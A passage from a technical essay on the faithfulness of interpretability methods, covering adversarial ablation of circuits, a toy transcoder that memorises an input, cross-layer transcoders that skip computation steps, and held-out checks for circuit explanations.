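| Both | 2 | 0 |
| Neither | 2 | 0 |
| Only +6 | 8 | 6 |
| Only −6 | −4 | −6 |

The usual test compares the first two rows, which have the same output. Ablating only the −6 gives 8, which shows that the circuit omits a part that matters. If neither excluded part mattered, all four rows would have an output of 2.

One remedy is to keep the circuit intact and ablate different subsets of everything else. Trying every subset is impossible for a large graph, since even 100 excluded parts have 2^100 subsets. Researchers can instead choose subsets at random (stochastic ablation) or use an optimiser to find the most damaging ones (adversarial ablation).

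Testing random subsets of the excluded parts can miss most of the error. Suppose 50 excluded parts contribute +0.5 each and another 50 contribute −0.5 each. If each part is removed with probability 1/2, the typical error is about 2.5, because most of the changes cancel. An adversary that removes only the 50 negative parts causes an error of 25.

### Results under adversarial ablation

VPD, the parameter decomposition described earlier, uses both kinds of ablation in training. Bushnaq and colleagues also tested pruning its graphs for a single prediction with and without these ablations. On "The princess lost her crown", the original model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". The table shows the probability of "her" for two pruned graphs. In the first results column, each mask equals the part's causal importance, so parts outside the graph are fully off.

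| Graph | Parts outside the graph off | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 nodes, pruned without subsets | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 nodes, pruned with random and adversarial masks | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six-node graph gives "her" a much higher probability than the model does, which is a warning sign even though the graph otherwise looks like an excellent explanation. One pathway carries femaleness from "princess", and another recognises a verb likely to precede a pronoun. The graph also predicts "her" when "lady" replaces "princess". But Bushnaq and colleagues explain that the six parts are enough to promote "her" without holding back other pathways that would predict something else.

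Random masks didn't reveal this problem, and pruning with them alone produced a 14-node graph whose probability also fell below 0.0005 under adversarial masks. The 150-node graph did far better but still lost some of the model's probability, so it probably leaves something out too. It also has 25 times as many nodes as the first graph, and the researchers did not try to explain all of them.

A second prompt gives better evidence that the adversarial test reflects what the original model needs. After "< u , v", the original model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing the output parts of the second attention layer at the last position lowers this to 0.015, so the model needs them. When the same parts were removed from the pruned graph, the probability stayed at about 1 with everything outside the graph off, but it fell to 0.021 under adversarial masks. The ordinary test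 would therefore have wrongly implied that the layer was unnecessary, while the adversarial result matched the experiment on the original model.

Bushnaq and colleagues believe the same weakness affects much of the published work on finding circuits with masks. Cancellation can occur with any such method, but how often it matters will vary, and two prompts in a four-layer model can't establish how often.

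### Why the adversary needs limits

An adversary with complete freedom would reject good explanations as well as bad ones. In superposition, a model can contain many circuits that are inactive on a given input but still add a little random interference. Suppose 100 inactive circuits each add either 0.5 or −0.5. Their sum is usually small, so it has little effect on the model's output. But an adversary can remove every circuit that adds −0.5, leaving a large positive sum.

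Random interference changes from input to input, unlike a systematic omission, so Bushnaq and colleagues make the adversary use the same choices for a whole batch when they evaluate a decomposition. If the signs of the 100 contributions are random on each of 64 inputs, one shared choice can typically raise the average output by at most about 2.5, compared with 25 when the adversary chooses separately for each input. The adversary would still expose parts that contribute +6 and −6 on every input.

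This restriction isn't possible when researchers prune a graph for a single prompt. In that case, the adversary controls only the masks for parts with some causal importance on that prompt, and the other masks are random. The six-node graph may therefore have failed partly because the adversary adapted to one sentence. A fairer test would be to choose the adversary's masks using some prompts and apply them to other prompts of the same kind.

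Even with shared choices, the complete decomposition fails against a strong enough adversary. Its KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial optimisation, 3.84 after 80 and 25.3 after 160. Guessing evenly among the model's 50,277 tokens gives a divergence of at most 10.8, so after 160 steps the decomposition matched the original model much less closely than a uniform guess would.

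Bushnaq and colleagues think their decomposition should be more robust, but they don't expect it to survive unlimited optimisation. They suggest asking whether it survives the ablations someone would realistically make, for example to remove knowledge of biology. This standard is reasonable, but which ablations are realistic depends on how the decomposition is used, so an adversarial score means little without the number of optimisation steps and the restrictions on the adversary.

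Robustness also determines whether explanations of single inputs can be combined. Suppose a circuit for one prompt keeps the part that contributes +2 and excludes the parts that contribute +6 and −6, while a circuit for a second prompt needs the +6 part. The combined circuit would include the +2 and +6 parts, so it would give 8 on the first prompt instead of 2. If the first circuit had passed the subset test, adding parts from the second would not have changed the output on the first prompt.

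### A transcoder that memorises

A decomposition can contain the wrong mechanism even before pruning. Dunefsky and colleagues train transcoders with a loss that penalises output errors and active latents, but neither penalty depends on how the MLP computes its output.

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows how the penalty on active latents can favour a different mechanism. The "model" in this informal note from Anthropic takes the absolute value of each entry of its input:

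yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Each entry of a typical input is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on such inputs learns almost exactly the right latents, one for each sign of each entry.

Olah then repeated one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), in the data. When p made up 5 per cent of the data, the transcoder learned a latent that responded to p and output p. The latents for the first three entries shifted so they no longer responded to p. The transcoder had memorised an input that the original function treats like any other.

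A simple version of this latent has the activation ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2). On p its activation is 1, so it writes (1, 1, 1) and replaces three latents with one. If p makes up 5 per cent of the data, this replacement lowers the average L0 by 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 without increasing the error. The reward for forming the latent grows with both the frequency of p and the strength of the penalty, which fits the finding that their product determines whether such latents form.

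The two mechanisms give different outputs on inputs near p. For (0.9, 1, 1), with zeros elsewhere, the correct output is the input itself. If only the memorising latent is active, its activation is 0.9 and it writes 0.9 to all three entries. This transcoder would look better on a frontier plot based on the training data, although it generalises worse.

The original function and the version with the memorising latent have different Jacobians even at p. In the original function, each output depends only on its own input, so only three of the nine Jacobian entries for the first three inputs and outputs are nonzero. With the memorising latent, all nine are nonzero. Olah therefore added a penalty on the squared difference between the two Jacobians, using random vectors to estimate it with little computation. This removed the memorising latent but left the latents for the three entries slightly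 distorted.

Matching Jacobians has its own problems. A transcoder can adjust its slopes by giving some latents large weights and very negative biases, so that they affect the Jacobian while being barely active. A perfect match may also be undesirable. If a feature is spread over ten neurons that also help represent other things, the layer's Jacobian will include small effects on those other things, which a good explanation should leave out.

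Olah gives a good reason to doubt that a chain of transcoders would implement an entirely different algorithm from the original model. Transcoders replace the model one step at a time, and each must predict the true output of its layer using a single nonlinear step, which leaves limited room for a different algorithm. Similarly, if two sorting programs had to have the same contents in memory after every operation, they would probably be the same program. The argument doesn't rule out errors within a layer, as the toy model shows, and it is weaker for CLTs.

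### Cross-layer transcoders that skip steps

A CLT also has to match the output of every layer, but it can compute a later layer's output directly from latents in an earlier one. A one-week research project tested whether this lets CLTs skip steps that the original model performs. The researchers built a two-layer network by hand to compute

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

where each input is 1 or −1, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. Four neurons in the first layer compute the two XORs. One neuron in the second layer combines their results.

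A CLT with 32 latents per layer, trained on all 16 possible inputs with a strong enough sparsity penalty, reconstructed both layers perfectly without using any latents in the second. Eight latents in the first layer served as a lookup table. Four detected the four inputs for which the whole expression is true, and four detected cases where one of the XORs is false. PLTs trained on the same network also reconstructed it perfectly, but their second-layer latents read the results of the XORs, as the real neuron does.

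The CLT's graph therefore has the right intermediate values but the wrong edges. It shows the inputs producing the XORs and, separately, producing the final answer, but in the real network, cutting the connection between the layers destroys the answer.

This happens because an active latent can write to additional layers with little or no increase in the sparsity penalty. If the penalty counts active latents, additional writing directions don't increase it. In Anthropic's version, the penalty depends on the combined length of a latent's writing directions. Four directions of length 1 have a combined length of √4 = 2, while four separate latents with one such direction each would total 4. Once the first-layer latents are active, using them to produce the second layer's output adds less to the penalty than activating another latent there.

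A lookup table is unusually easy to build for a network with only 16 possible inputs, so the researchers also looked for signs of skipping in language models. On GPT-2 small, a CLT often had more than three times as many active latents in the first layer as in later ones. PLTs trained in a similar way had about the same number in every layer. In attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2B that used a CLT, nearly all the direct contributions to the predicted token came from the first two layers, whereas with PLTs the contributions grew steadily through the layers.

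This evidence suggests skipping but doesn't establish it, because CLTs are meant to merge repeated features, and merging would also move activity and contributions toward the start of the graph. The Gemma comparison used a CLT and PLTs from different sources, so differences in training may explain part of the gap.

In one case study, Gemma-2-2B predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" in the MIT software licence. The PLT graph combines latents for forms of "sell" with latents for lists of present-tense verbs. The verb-list latents were active on 11 of 20 newly written prompts with such lists and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing them made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell", and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The researchers could not find matching latents in the CLT, whose graph made the completion look like pure memorisation.

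The experiment is evidence that the model has some general machinery for verb forms, but it does not show that the whole PLT graph is correct. The researchers acknowledge that the PLTs might have introduced an intermediate step that the model does not use. A commenter argued that the case shows only that this particular CLT missed a feature. The researchers replied that the training objective encourages CLTs to miss such features.

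Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide a partial check on a larger model in *Cross-Layer TopK*. They trained CLTs on the 36-layer Qwen3-8B and let training divide 360 active latents per token among the layers. The third layer got 13.8 latents, more than its low reconstruction error would suggest, and the last got 0.9. They consider the surplus in early layers consistent with latents there being able to write to many later layers while each counts only once toward the 360.

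But the number of active latents peaked in the middle of the model, at 14.4 in layer 16. From layer 5 to layer 27, it closely followed how hard each layer was to reconstruct when every layer had the same number of latents (a correlation of 0.85). The extreme concentration in GPT-2 small's first layer is therefore not a general property of CLTs. The low number of active latents in the last layers could mean either that the CLT skips steps or that earlier features persist, and Zhuo and colleagues did not test which.

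The most direct test is to break the connection between two layers in the original model. The behaviour should mostly survive if the later layer only amplifies a feature, but fail if that layer uses the earlier result to compute something new. The researchers who built the XOR network also suggest penalising each writing direction separately or limiting how many layers a latent can write to. A commenter who tried the first change on Qwen 3 saw little difference in how the active latents were distributed.

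### Whether to optimise the frontier

The weight-sparse replication concludes that researchers should not aim only to improve the frontier of circuit size and task loss. The replication itself adopted zero ablation because it improved that frontier, and only later was zero ablation suspected of having made the circuits less faithful.

Scores are most informative when nobody has trained on them. Bushnaq and colleagues report the loss with only the important subcomponents switched on, but leave it out of VPD's training because training on it could easily make it almost perfect without capturing any more of the model's computation. The same applies to Zhuo and colleagues' method for allocating latents across layers. It lowered the average FVU from 27.6 to 27.1 per cent and improved the completeness and replacement scores of attribution graphs, but none of these scores would reveal a skipped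 step.

The frontier is still useful for finding candidates and for rejecting circuits that are both large and inaccurate, but the final explanation should not be chosen by its position on the frontier alone. Suppose two circuits for the two-name task have the same loss. One has 10 nodes and scores 0.02 on same-gender prompts, and the other has 14 nodes and scores 0.79. The first ranks higher on the frontier because it is smaller, but the second is the better explanation because its score is much closer to the model's 0.81. A circuit that scored 1.00 would also be worse than the second, since the aim is to describe the model rather than to do the task as well as possible.

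These failures suggest good held-out checks. Researchers can write prompts on which rival rules give different answers, and exclude those prompts from pruning. They can repeat the search with many seeds and report how many of the resulting circuits pass, not only the best circuit's result. Running the search on a nonsense task shows how small a circuit it can find for a behaviour the model lacks. Comparing each node's activations in the circuit and in the full model would reveal changes in the node's role. For transcoders, the equivalent is to test inputs close to common training examples but not among them.

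These checks lose their value if researchers keep adjusting the method until it passes them. VPD's evaluation partly avoids this problem. VPD training reuses one set of adversarial masks and updates it three times per step, while the evaluation starts with new masks and optimises them for longer. Prompts also need to be split, with one set for tuning and another for the final test.

The replication's author expects attribution graphs to be more faithful than circuits found with trained masks, because pruning an attribution graph doesn't directly minimise the prediction loss. The author still recommends looking for graphs that make clearly wrong predictions about new prompts, as many of the two-name circuits did.
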